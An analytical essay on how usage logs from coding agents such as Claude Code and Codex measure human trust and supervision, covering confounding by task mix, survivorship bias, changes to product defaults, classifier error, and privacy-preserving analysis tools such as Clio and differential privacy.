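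A fairer comparison would estimate how long a human would need for the tasks people delegate. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) does this for a sample of individual Codex users. By May 2026, 70.2% had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had made at least one that would take more than eight hours. An AI model produced these estimates, and OpenAI describes them as directional. One large request also doesn't show how someone usually works. But a sizeable minority of users were evidently willing to hand over more than a full day's work, which turn lengths alone wouldn't show. Whether that was wise depends on how often the agent succeeded and how carefully they checked the result.

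### Several agents at once

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the longer study behind OpenAI's figures, measured how many hours of Codex turns each person ran in a day. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee ran 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours, up nearly 88% since April 7.

A day can contain 71 hours of agent work because the study adds up turns that run at the same time. Someone at that level has an average of three agents running day and night. If they spend eight hours a day at their desk and can watch one agent at a time, they can watch at most 11% of the running time. We expect such a person to interrupt less per hour of agent work than someone with a single agent, even if both people trusted their agents equally.

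During the week studied, 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of users in other organisations never had two agents running at once, compared with 10.7% at OpenAI. At some point that week, 28.6% of OpenAI employees had five or more running. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI is an unusually favourable environment, where staff know the models well and have no usage limits. Outside OpenAI, daily running time for the heaviest users (the 99th percentile) also grew, by about 25% in organisations and 50% among individuals.

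OpenAI's running times are hard to compare with Anthropic's because of how OpenAI counts them. It includes pauses of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses and removes longer ones, which often mean that the agent is waiting for the user. An agent that waits 25 minutes for an answer could therefore appear to have been working throughout. The study also reports daily totals, so one three-hour turn looks the same as sixty three-minute turns, even though a person with sixty turns had to give sixty instructions and had many more chances to look at the work.

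### What people do while an agent runs

Logs rarely show whether the user was watching, so Pu, Cai and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people directly. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), they interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily, and asked each to describe two or three recent waits for an agent in detail instead of saying what they usually did.

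Ten of the 12 said they often watch the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. Eleven said they switch to another work task, and seven mentioned using their phone or social media, so the same person may watch one turn closely and miss the next entirely. People found it hard to decide what to do because they couldn't predict how long the agent would take. One said it might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

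Watching sometimes worked. One person saw the agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it, which is the kind of interruption Anthropic describes as active monitoring. But most found the agent's running account of its work hard to follow, and one often missed when a run finished despite watching for it. In the formula, *w* may be fairly high for these users while *n* is low. Practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had similar trouble, and several skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because it took too much time or contained too much information. *Too Long to Watch* also includes a participant without a technical background who couldn't judge what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it". That person would probably interrupt very little, but their trust isn't based on how reliable the agent is.

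A product's design can change how much people notice. Pu and colleagues built a side panel that lists decisions the agent has made and lets the user ask about them during the run. In a test with 16 people, participants spent less time away from the task when they had the panel, and it helped them notice decisions their instructions hadn't specified, which they would otherwise have found only in the finished work. A company that added such a panel might see its interrupt rate rise even if the agent's reliability and users' initial trust hadn't changed.

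### What video added to Autopilot's records

Researchers faced the same problem with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed while the driver remains responsible. When the driver takes back control, the car records a disengagement, much as Claude Code might record an interruption. The record alone doesn't show whether there was any danger or whether the driver had been paying attention.

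For *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman and colleagues (2019) studied recordings of real drives. According to Slashdot's *MIT Study*, the data covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot. The researchers reviewed 18,928 disengagements for what they called tricky situations and judged whether the driver had anticipated each one or responded in time. Several people labelled each situation until they agreed.

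The researchers found 8,729 tricky situations, less than half the number of disengagements, so drivers evidently often took over when nothing difficult was happening, as users do when they interrupt an agent that has made no mistake. According to Slashdot's summary, which gives a slightly lower total of 8,682, drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of the tricky situations and responded quickly in another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% fell into an "other" category, and there were no slow or missed responses. The researchers concluded that these drivers stayed vigilant enough to supervise the system.

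The absence of missed responses in the MIT study of Autopilot drivers offers limited reassurance, because the researchers started from moments when the driver took over. If a driver failed to notice a hazard but the car got through it safely, there might be no disengagement to review. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* argued that the study fell well short of showing that concerns about Autopilot were unfounded. Interruption logs have the same gap, since a turn with an unnoticed mistake looks like any other uninterrupted turn.

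A later study from the same MIT data programme examined 290 occasions when drivers took over from Autopilot, according to Input, and compared their glances with Autopilot on and off. ScienceAlert reports that 22% of the glances away from the road that the researchers analysed lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4% when the driver was in control. This may be consistent with the earlier result, since drivers may look away for longer on easy stretches and still look back in time for difficult ones. But a driver who takes over in time may have spent much of the previous minute looking away from the road.

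## How experience, task mix and default settings change the numbers

Anthropic's evidence that experienced users supervise Claude Code differently is that they interrupt it more often and turn off permission prompts more often. In its February report, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions in full auto-approve, and that the share grew to over 40% by 750 sessions. Because the rise was gradual, Anthropic took it as a sign of growing trust.

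Anthropic also suggested that some people may have wanted the agent to work more independently from the start but taken a while to change the setting, since prompts were on by default at the time. They would have learned how to configure the product without changing their opinion of the agent.

The average can rise with experience even if no user changes their opinion or habits, because experienced users may do different work from newer ones.

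### The same habits with different work

Suppose we sort sessions into simple ones, such as writing documentation, and risky ones, such as changing a live database. Every user runs 50% of simple sessions and 10% of risky sessions in full auto-approve. Newer users' work is 25% simple, so their overall rate is

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%

Experienced users' work is 75% simple, so theirs is

0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%

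These totals roughly match Anthropic's, but an experienced user with a risky job is exactly as cautious as a newcomer with the same job.

The total can also fall while users become bolder. Suppose the experienced users raise their rates from 50% to 60% for simple sessions and from 10% to 20% for risky ones. Over the same period their employer gives them harder work, and the simple share falls from 75% to 25%. Their overall rate drops from 40% to

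0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

A manager who saw only the total would probably conclude that people trusted the agent less, even though they had become more willing to turn off the prompts for both kinds of work.

To separate the two influences, let *m* be the simple share of sessions, *s* the auto-approve rate for simple sessions and *r* the rate for risky ones. The total is *ms* + (1 − *m*)*r*. We write Δ for the change in a quantity and a bar for the average of its values before and after. The change in the total is then the sum of two parts:

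change from rates = *m̄*Δ*s* + (1 − *m̄*)Δ*r*

change from mix = Δ*m*(*s̄* − *r̄*)

The table applies this to both examples and to a third, in which the overall auto-approve rate again rises from 20% to 40% but the work gets riskier. In the third example, the share of simple sessions falls from 75% to 25%, while the auto-approve rate rises from 25% to 70% for simple sessions and from 5% to 30% for risky ones.

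| Example | Change from rates | Change from mix | Change in the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same habits, simpler work | 0 points | +20 points | +20 points |
| Bolder habits, riskier work | +10 points | −20 points | −10 points |
| Much bolder habits, riskier work | +35 points | −15 points | +20 points |

So a 20-point rise could hide no change in habits at all, or a change of 35 points.

Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in an older population and a younger one. We could also weight the rates by the old mix or the new mix instead of the average. The choice makes no difference in the first two examples. But suppose the simple share rises from 25% to 75%, the rate for simple sessions rises from 50% to 70%, and the rate for risky sessions stays at 10%. The total then rises by 35 points, and changed rates account for 5 of them with the old mix, 15 with the new mix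 and 10 with the average. When the answers differ that much, it's best to report the whole range.

### How much real work shifts

By the same formula, a 20-point rise without any change in habits requires a 50-point shift towards simple work if the gap between the two auto-approve rates is 40 points, as in the first example. A 20-point shift would be enough only if people auto-approved every simple session and no risky ones.

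Anthropic's later study sorted about 400,000 Claude Code sessions into nine kinds of work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, grew from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing documents and analysing data grew from about 10% to 20%.

Together, the growing categories gained about 17 points. If people were 40 points more likely to auto-approve this work than the work it replaced, the overall rate would rise by about 7 points. Even with the largest possible gap, it would rise by only 17. A shift of this size could therefore account for a good part of the 20-point rise in auto-approval, but not all of it.

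However, these figures compare months, while the auto-approve figures compare users with different amounts of experience. The nine categories are also broad enough that the work within them can change. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace. By this measure, the average value of a fixing session rose by about 32% over the seven months, so people were evidently asking for different kinds of fixes.

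Evidence about how work varies with experience is mixed. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 accepted pull requests written by coding agents. Core developers, the established contributors to a project, mainly gave agents documentation and testing, while peripheral developers used them for a broader range of tasks. If documentation and testing are the safer tasks, this resembles the first example. However, core developers are experienced with the project and may be new to the agent.

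The March report of the Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, shows the opposite pattern (Anthropic, 2026). People who had signed up for Anthropic's chat product earlier used it more for work and less for personal matters, and their prompts required almost one more year of schooling to understand for each extra year since sign-up. If experienced Claude Code users also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic suggests they may, the third example could be closer to the truth and their habits could have changed by more than 20 points.

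Survey answers suggest that people do auto-approve simple work more often. Among practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 98.1% were more likely to let an agent read things without changing them, 69.2% were less likely to let it delete files, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

But in the February report's sample of API calls, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones. This doesn't quite contradict the survey, since a complex task such as writing a compiler may put very little at risk. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence. If the second explanation is right, differences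 in users' experience distort the comparison between tasks.

### Comparing people on the same task

The March report in the Anthropic Economic Index shows how to adjust for such differences. It tests whether people who had signed up at least six months earlier had more success with Claude than newer users. Claude itself classified each conversation in a sample from February 5 to 12 as successful or not.

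Long-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. They might have brought Claude tasks that it was better at, so Anthropic compared the two groups within the same narrow task, such as corporate financial analysis and valuation. The advantage shrank to about 3 points, so about 2 of the original 5 points seem to come from the choice of task.

Anthropic also adjusted for the Claude model people used, the country they were in and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use. The advantage rose to about 4 points, so these differences had, on balance, made it look smaller. Adjustment may also increase the difference in auto-approval, so an analyst can't assume that the unadjusted difference is the most that experience could account for.

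The study of Claude Code sessions made a similar comparison for actions per prompt. The gap between novice and expert sessions described earlier equals about 24% more actions for each step up the expertise scale. That fell to 9% after Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, the month, the model and other differences. Claude also produced more text per prompt for experts, about 3,200 words compared with 600 for novices. This is an increase of roughly 52% per step, or 13% after adjustment.

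Much of the apparent effect of expertise was thus associated with differences in the work, the model or the month. The remainder is still large enough to matter, but expertise may not explain all of it. Claude rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by how precisely the user gave directions. A long, precise instruction might earn a high rating and also give Claude more to do, so the two measures would be correlated even if the user's knowledge made no difference.

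Anthropic could run the same comparison for auto-approval, since it can already classify each session's work. The main text of the February report gives the auto-approve rate only by experience, without adjusting for tasks.

### People who leave and people who join

Adjusting for tasks doesn't correct for differences between the people in the two groups. The March report acknowledges this problem, known as survivorship bias. Someone who tried Claude a year earlier and gave up isn't in the February sample, so the long-standing users who remain are probably the ones it worked well for.

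This could produce the whole rise in auto-approval. Suppose 1,000 people start using an agent. Of these, 200 are bold and run 60% of their sessions in full auto-approve, and 800 are cautious and run 10%. The overall rate is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%

Most people stop or use the agent only occasionally, but 60 of the bold users and 40 of the cautious ones reach 750 sessions. Bold users now make up 60% of the group, so the rate is

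0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%

The rate has doubled, but nobody has become bolder.

Users who reached 750 sessions were unusual. The figures in the February report cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the report came out 152 days later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, weekends included. A high auto-approve rate may also be partly a cause of experience, because someone who doesn't have to answer prompts can start another session while the first one runs.

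Differences between developers make this explanation more plausible. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, how much autonomy an agent got depended far more on the developer than on the activity. If the same is true of auto-approval, a change in which developers remain in the data could shift the average more than a change in their tasks.

People who join at different times can differ too. Early adopters of a coding agent may be more technical than those who sign up once their colleagues have it. Anthropic excluded the earliest adopters by using only people who joined after September 19, but this couldn't remove the problem entirely. People who joined when the user base doubled in early 2026 could count toward the figure for newer users, but almost none had time to count toward the figure for users with 750 sessions.

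A user's 750th session also comes months after their 10th, by which time the agent may have improved. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 the following February. Someone who auto-approved more in January than in October may have been responding to a more reliable model, and a newcomer in January might have responded the same way. Trust that rises in step with reliability is at least as well calibrated as before.

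These influences are hard to separate completely. If we measure experience in days, a user's experience is the date we observe them minus their sign-up date, so two people with different amounts of experience must have joined on different days, been observed on different days, or both. Counting sessions loosens this connection, since some people use the agent more than others, but then we're comparing heavy users with light ones.

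### When people choose tasks because of trust

People may choose tasks *because* they trust the agent. If so, adjusting for task mix, as we have done so far, removes part of what we want to measure.

Suppose Lena writes her own documentation at first and uses the agent only when she is stuck on a difficult database problem. She watches it closely because the work is risky. The agent does well, and after a few months she also lets it write the documentation, usually with the prompts off. Simple sessions have gone from 25% to 75% of her total, and her auto-approve rate has gone from 20% to 40%. The formula attributes all 20 points to the change in mix, because her habits within each kind of work haven't changed. But she handed over the documentation because she had come to trust the agent.

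Suppose instead that Marco's sessions change in exactly the same way because his employer moved him to the documentation team. The formula gives the same result, but this time excluding trust is correct.

The adjusted figure therefore shows only whether people auto-approve more when they do the same work, and leaves out any trust they express by giving the agent new work. The unadjusted figure includes that trust, but also includes changes in task mix caused by reassignments, school holidays and seasonal deadlines. In the March report, for example, Anthropic found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of chat conversations between November and February while personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and it attributes part of the fall in coursework to students' winter break.

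Model choice causes the same difficulty. If experienced users have learned to give hard jobs to the strongest model and turn off the prompts when they do, holding the model constant removes part of the effect of experience. Holding the country constant is much safer, because trust in a coding agent rarely affects where people live.

Agent logs contain only the jobs that people chose to hand over, so to tell Lena from Marco, an analyst would also need records of work that people did without the agent. Lena wrote documentation all along, so the project's history would show about the same amount of it before and after, with the agent now writing most of it. Marco's history would show much more documentation after his move.

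### When the product changes

A product change can shift the numbers more than months of experience. The clearest case is Claude Code, which made auto mode the default in August, first on the Pro, Max and Team plans. A new version had extended the default to every plan by September 28, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described it. In late October, auto mode also became the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

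People who had already chosen a different default kept it. Suppose 25% of sessions start in bypass mode, as Anthropic reported that summer, and in two-thirds of the others the user has never chosen a default. When the default changes, the sessions with no chosen default move to auto mode, and the share of all sessions that run without routine prompts rises from 25% to 75% without any user making a decision.

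A stricter analyst might not count auto mode as full auto-approve, since an automated check still reviews the actions. Under that definition, the break in the data is smaller and could reverse direction. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks. If such engineers move from bypass mode to auto mode, the full auto-approve rate falls, even though they still don't want to answer prompts.

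The new default could even reverse the relationship between experience and apparent trust. A person who joins in September starts without routine prompts, while a veteran who chose manual mode still has them. If we count auto mode as running without prompts, newcomers may now look more trusting than experienced users. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, version 2.1.251 fixed a bug that could start the first launch on a new installation in manual mode even when auto mode was the account's default. Until then, those first sessions would have made some new users look more cautious than they were.

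OpenAI's Codex has had a similar change since April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. It illustrates the mode with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. The main agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

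Auto-review thus cuts the user's decisions from 720 to 3, all about actions that the reviewing agent flagged as too dangerous. Suppose a user would have refused 7 of the 720 actions, for an approval rate of 99%. With Auto-review, the same user decides only those 3 and refuses 2, so their approval rate falls to 33%. Claude Code's auto mode selects cases in a similar way. It returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so the prompts that follow come from sessions in which something has already gone wrong.

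Smaller changes affect the other signals. On July 1, 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that let the agent continue if the user hadn't answered its question within 60 seconds (Alders, 2026, *Claude Code*). Version 2.1.200 then turned this off by default, according to its release notes (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*). While it was on, a user who stepped away could have produced a long autonomous turn. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so making auto mode the default probably lengthened turns too.

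In September, Anthropic added a key that interrupts the current turn and sends any messages the user has queued. People who had been waiting for the agent to finish could then add a detail immediately, which an analyst might count as closer supervision. The same month, Anthropic fixed a bug that triggered permission prompts in long sessions for `git` commands that only read a project's history. Users would presumably have approved nearly all of those prompts, so the bug would have raised the approval rate.

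Some product changes give people good reason to rely on an agent more, even if they don't think it has become more reliable. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would lead them to grant agents more autonomy. Reliability came up in 66% of the answers, but 59% mentioned limits on what the agent can do, a clearer view of what it is doing or a way to reverse its mistakes. One developer wanted to know that "every change could be cleanly reverted when something goes wrong". If a company adds a good undo button, a bad action does less harm, so by the checking threshold derived earlier it makes sense to check less often. Auto-approval would then rise even if people's estimates of the error rate stayed the same.

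Measurement methods can also change. For the June report in the Economic Index series, Anthropic (2026) sampled data at a higher rate and used a new classifier to label what each conversation produced. These are improvements, but an apparent shift in people's work between two reports could come from the new labels. An analyst can check by running the old and new classifiers on the same sample.

### Telling the explanations apart

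The most useful step would be to follow the same users over time. Using the sessions it already has, Anthropic could take everyone who reached 750 sessions and check how often they used full auto-approve in their first 50. In the example of bold and cautious users, the 100 who remained would have auto-approved 40% of their sessions from the beginning, so their rate would not have risen. If the real users started near 20%, they did change, and we could rule out survivorship as the main explanation.

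Following users over time doesn't show why they changed, because their work, the model and the product would all have changed too. The result would also apply only to people who kept using the agent, so it should be reported with the early auto-approve rate of those who left. People who quit after the agent deleted their files may have had well-founded views about how far to trust it.

An analyst could correct for some of the changes in work by calculating the auto-approve rate within fixed task categories, then combining the rates using one unchanging mix. With a mix of half simple and half risky sessions, both groups in the first example have an adjusted rate of 30%, which correctly shows that their habits are the same. In the second example, the adjusted rate rises from 30% to 40% while the raw rate falls from 40% to 30%.

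Task categories should depend on what the user asked for, not on how the session went. Otherwise a routine job that ended in a deleted database might count as risky only because the user wasn't watching. The categories also need to be narrow enough to separate a spelling correction from a repair to the payment system, though very narrow categories contain too few sessions to give reliable rates. As Lena's case shows, the analyst should publish changes in the task mix alongside the adjusted rate, because users may show some of their trust through the tasks they give the agent.

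Staggered releases offer another way to measure a default's effect. Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August but stayed optional on Enterprise plans for a while. Suppose the share of sessions without routine prompts rose from 40% to 80% on the plans that changed and from 40% to 45% on Enterprise plans over the same two weeks. Something other than the default seems to have added about 5 points on all plans, so the default added about 35. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences.

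A result like that would show that many people stay in whatever mode the product gives them, so their choice of mode would be weak evidence of trust. Switching back to Manual would be stronger evidence, especially if people did it mainly for risky work.

The comparison assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new default, which is doubtful here. Administrators at enterprise customers can set the mode for everyone. On August 7, a week before the default changed, Anthropic also stopped charging Claude Code users on the affected plans for auto mode's extra processing, so some people may have switched to save money. Comparing usage just before and just after August 14 would reduce the influence of gradual trends such as growing experience, but it would still be difficult to separate the effect of the price cut from that of the new default without randomly assigning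 the default.

The August release may also have produced unusually direct evidence. Anthropic said people who had set a different default might see a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch to auto mode. Most records of a permission mode don't show whether the user ever thought about it, but anyone who saw this prompt had to answer it. An analyst could compare the answers of newer and experienced users who had the same default and did similar work. Some users, though, might have answered "no" just to dismiss the prompt and get back to work.

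## What privacy protection removes from the data

Reading the sessions behind these figures would answer many of the questions the figures leave open, such as whether an interrupted turn had gone wrong or whether a refused command was dangerous. Companies rarely let anyone read the sessions, and the methods they use instead remove some of the details that a study of trust needs.

### Why analysts seldom read sessions

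*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) lists several obstacles to studying how people use AI systems. Users share sensitive personal and business information. Reviewing conversations is repetitive and sometimes distressing, and people send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep the data private, since competitors could use it to learn about their customers.

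A few Anthropic employees can read conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing its usage rules. For research, the company uses Clio, a system in which AI models read the conversations and analysts see only descriptions and counts for groups of conversations. Anthropic used its privacy-preserving tool for the February report on autonomy and for later figures on the mix of tasks.

### How Clio works

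Suppose Clio processes a session in which a developer asks an agent to remove old customer records and the agent deletes a table it should have kept. In the 2024 design, Claude first answers set questions about the session, such as what the user asked for. Each answer is called a facet. Claude must answer open-ended questions in at most two sentences, without names, addresses or any other proper nouns, so the answer might be "The user asked for help removing old records from a database". Ordinary software computes simpler facets, such as the number of turns.

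Clio then converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard method called k-means groups the embeddings into clusters. Claude reads 50 answers from each cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then names the cluster. Our session might end up in "Maintain and clean up databases".

Next, Clio drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. Finally, another AI model rates how private each description is, and Clio removes any that could identify a person or a small group. An analyst who looks up our session's cluster will learn about the lost table only if somebody asked about unwanted deletions at the start.

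Clio identifies topics well. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations in 20 known categories, and it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, about 10% contained private information. An AI auditor that had scored 98% on a separate test found private information in 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

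For safety investigations, Anthropic skips the minimum sizes and the final audit, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The company can therefore investigate a rare, serious case that its published research would leave out.

### What has changed since 2024

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) covered only consumer chats, but Anthropic has since used the Clio tool on Claude Code sessions and API calls. It renamed the tool "Anthropic Insights" in August 2026, according to an update to the study.

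Anthropic also plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published clusters. They couldn't, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Larger minimums would make such links harder to find, but would also hide more unusual cases.

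### Rare mistakes and small groups

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". This seriously limits its use for studying trust, because one approved command that wipes a live database may do more harm than thousands of approved changes that contain typos.

Suppose a study covers 250,000 sessions and users approve a disastrous command in 25 of them, or 1 in 10,000. If the minimum cluster size is 50, those 25 sessions can't form a published cluster even if Clio groups them perfectly. Anthropic sometimes merges clusters that are too small, so the 25 might instead appear under a label that mostly describes something harmless.

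A researcher could ask about disastrous commands directly and count the answers. But to judge whether trust matches reliability, they would also need to know who approved the commands and for what kind of work. Five levels of experience, nine kinds of work and three permission modes make 135 combinations, averaging about 1,850 sessions each. Even if 1 session in 1,000 contained an approved bad action, a typical combination would have about two such sessions. Anthropic also suppresses combinations with too few users, so the researcher might learn the overall rate but not whether experienced users do better on risky work.

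The February report applies similar minimums to API customers. If only one hospital had an agent that changed prescriptions, the agent might be missing from the report's chart of risk and autonomy, however dangerous it was.

Clio also loses detail from long sessions because it assigns each conversation to one cluster. Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand and found that 96% were accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the user's requests. A summary of an agent session with 200 good edits and one bad deletion could easily omit the deletion.

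### Missing links and missing people

The API data in the February report also lacks detail, though more because of how customers build their agents than because of privacy. Anthropic couldn't link the API calls into sessions. Claude may see from a call's context that a user refused an earlier action, but what the user did next appears only in a later call, which may not be in the sample. Anthropic also can't tell how experienced an API user is, so the data can't show whether people check less as they gain experience.

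Analysts also can't see checks that happen outside the product. Suppose a bank's agent drafts 500 payments, and a clerk reviews all of them in another program before sending them. The transcript would show no sign of a human, so the agent would look unsupervised to an analyst.

Some users are missing from the data. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of its usage data. For one of them, METR, the Claude Code sample came only from consumer users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic included no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers. People who agree to share their data may well trust the company more than those who refuse. If 40% of users agree and auto-approve half their sessions, while the rest auto-approve a quarter, the sample will show an auto-approval rate of 50% when the rate for all users is 35%. The February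 report's Claude Code figures don't have this particular problem, since they cover all interactive use by people who signed up after its cut-off date.

Business data may become harder to study. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that keeps data in cloud storage that the customer, rather than Anthropic, controls.

Outside researchers also can't yet follow the same people over time. Each study in the pilot drew a new random sample, which makes it harder to identify anyone by combining studies.

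### How often is a human in the loop?

In the February report's API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Claude made this judgement from the context of each call. When Anthropic checked some of the judgements by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words without that person directing the agent, for instance if the agent is moderating their message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. (One footnote attaches the bound to a different figure, the 80% of calls from agents with at least one safeguard, but its reason is again that Claude overestimated human involvement.)

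We can estimate how far the true figure might be below 73%. A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it detects, here the calls with a human involved that Claude labels correctly. Its *specificity* is the share of other calls that it correctly labels as having no human involved. If *t* is the true share of calls with a human involved, then

observed share = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*)

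The first part counts correct detections and the second counts false alarms. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Claude was nearly always right when it found no human, so it must have missed very few humans, and we can set its sensitivity to 100%. The February report's main text doesn't give the specificity, so the table uses several values.

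| Specificity | True share with a human involved, if Claude reports 73% |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 73% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 70% | 61% |
| 50% | 46% |

The conclusion that most calls have a human involved would hold even if the classifier were fairly inaccurate, but not if it mislabeled half the calls with no human. The 73% figure is an upper bound only on the involvement visible in the transcript. If many customers review their agents' work elsewhere, as the bank's clerk does, the share of actions that a person checks could be higher.

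Classification errors can also distort comparisons. Claude found human involvement in 87% of API calls for the simplest tasks and 67% of calls for highly complex ones. If the true share were 67% for both, Claude could still produce these results by making no mistakes on complex tasks and wrongly labeling 61% of the simple calls that had no human involvement. That would be a very large difference in accuracy, so the gap is probably at least partly real.

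### False alarms and rare events

The same formula gives much worse results for rare events. Suppose a classifier with 99% specificity checks 100,000 sessions for disastrous actions that users approved, and there are none. It will still flag about 1,000 sessions, and an analyst will report a rate of 1%.

If 100 of 100,000 sessions contain a disaster and the classifier detects 90 of them, it will flag about 1,089 sessions, of which 92% are false alarms. The formula recovers the true rate of 0.1%, but only if the analyst knows the specificity almost exactly. If the specificity were 98.9% instead of 99%, false alarms alone could account for all 1,089. Measuring it to within 0.1 percentage points would require someone to check about 38,000 harmless sessions by hand, which the privacy rules are meant to avoid.

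The February report's estimate that only 0.8% of actions appear irreversible could come entirely from classifier errors. A classifier that correctly labels 99.2% of reversible actions would report about 0.8% even if every action were reversible. For most of the flagged actions to be truly irreversible, it would have to label more than about 99.6% of reversible actions correctly. The true rate could also be higher than 0.8% if the classifier misses many irreversible actions.

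A very low observed rate shows that false alarms are rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations and found that about 0.002% involved requests that broke the company's election rules. That would be five conversations in a simple random sample of that size. The false-alarm rate can't have been much above 0.002%, or the observed rate would have been higher. But the figure doesn't show how many violations the classifier missed.

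A user's state of mind is harder to classify than the topic of a conversation. Anthropic warns that the accuracy figures in the original Clio paper don't apply to questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, which the paper didn't validate. If Claude has to name a problem in every conversation and can't answer "nothing notable", it will find one. It also tends to use severe labels, and can describe an AI agreeing with its user as "uncritical sycophancy". A study that asked Claude to describe how each user overtrusted the agent would probably find overtrust in every conversation.

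Researchers can check some labels without reading the sessions. In its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with automatic records and found that more than 90% of sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. But no automatic record shows whether a user noticed a mistake.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on AI models following instructions and on minimum sizes that someone chose. *Differential privacy* offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It adds random noise to published results, which limits how much anyone can learn about whether a particular record was in the data.

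The definition compares two datasets, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except that one has an extra record. A method *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + *δ*

The privacy parameter *ε* (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the chance of any result, and *δ* (delta) allows a small exception. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0, adding or removing one record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105.

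If each user adds at most one to a count, we can meet this standard by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is the most that one user can change the count, divided by *ε*, so here it is 1/0.1 = 10. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 14.

An error of 14 is negligible in a count of a million approvals, but it makes a count of 20 approvals of dangerous actions unreliable. The published number for those 20 has a 37% chance of being below 10 or above 30, and about a 7% chance of being below zero. A company could halve its users' approvals of dangerous actions without the published figures reliably showing it.

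The noise has to grow if users can contribute more than once. Suppose one developer can add up to 50 approvals to the total. To hide whether she is in the data, the noise has to be large enough to mask all 50, so its scale rises to 500 and its standard deviation to about 707. The analyst could instead count only one approval per user, which would keep the noise small but discard most of the data on the heaviest users, whose data we need to study experience.

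Publishing more statistics about the same people also weakens the guarantee. The basic rule is to add the *ε* values, so ten statistics with *ε* = 0.1 each have a total *ε* of 1.

### How much detail Urania loses

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to AI conversations. The system, developed at Google, resembles Clio but adds noise when it chooses cluster centres, counts the conversations in each cluster and selects keywords. For each conversation sampled from a cluster, an AI model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list. In a separate prompt, the model receives only the most common keywords, not the conversations, and writes a summary.

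Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats and compared its topics with those from a simplified version of Clio. The topic-overlap score fell from 0.723 at the weakest privacy setting to 0.078 at the strongest, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting was much looser than our example. Its values of *ε* for clustering, keywords and cluster sizes add up to 4, so one conversation could make a result up to about 55 times as likely.

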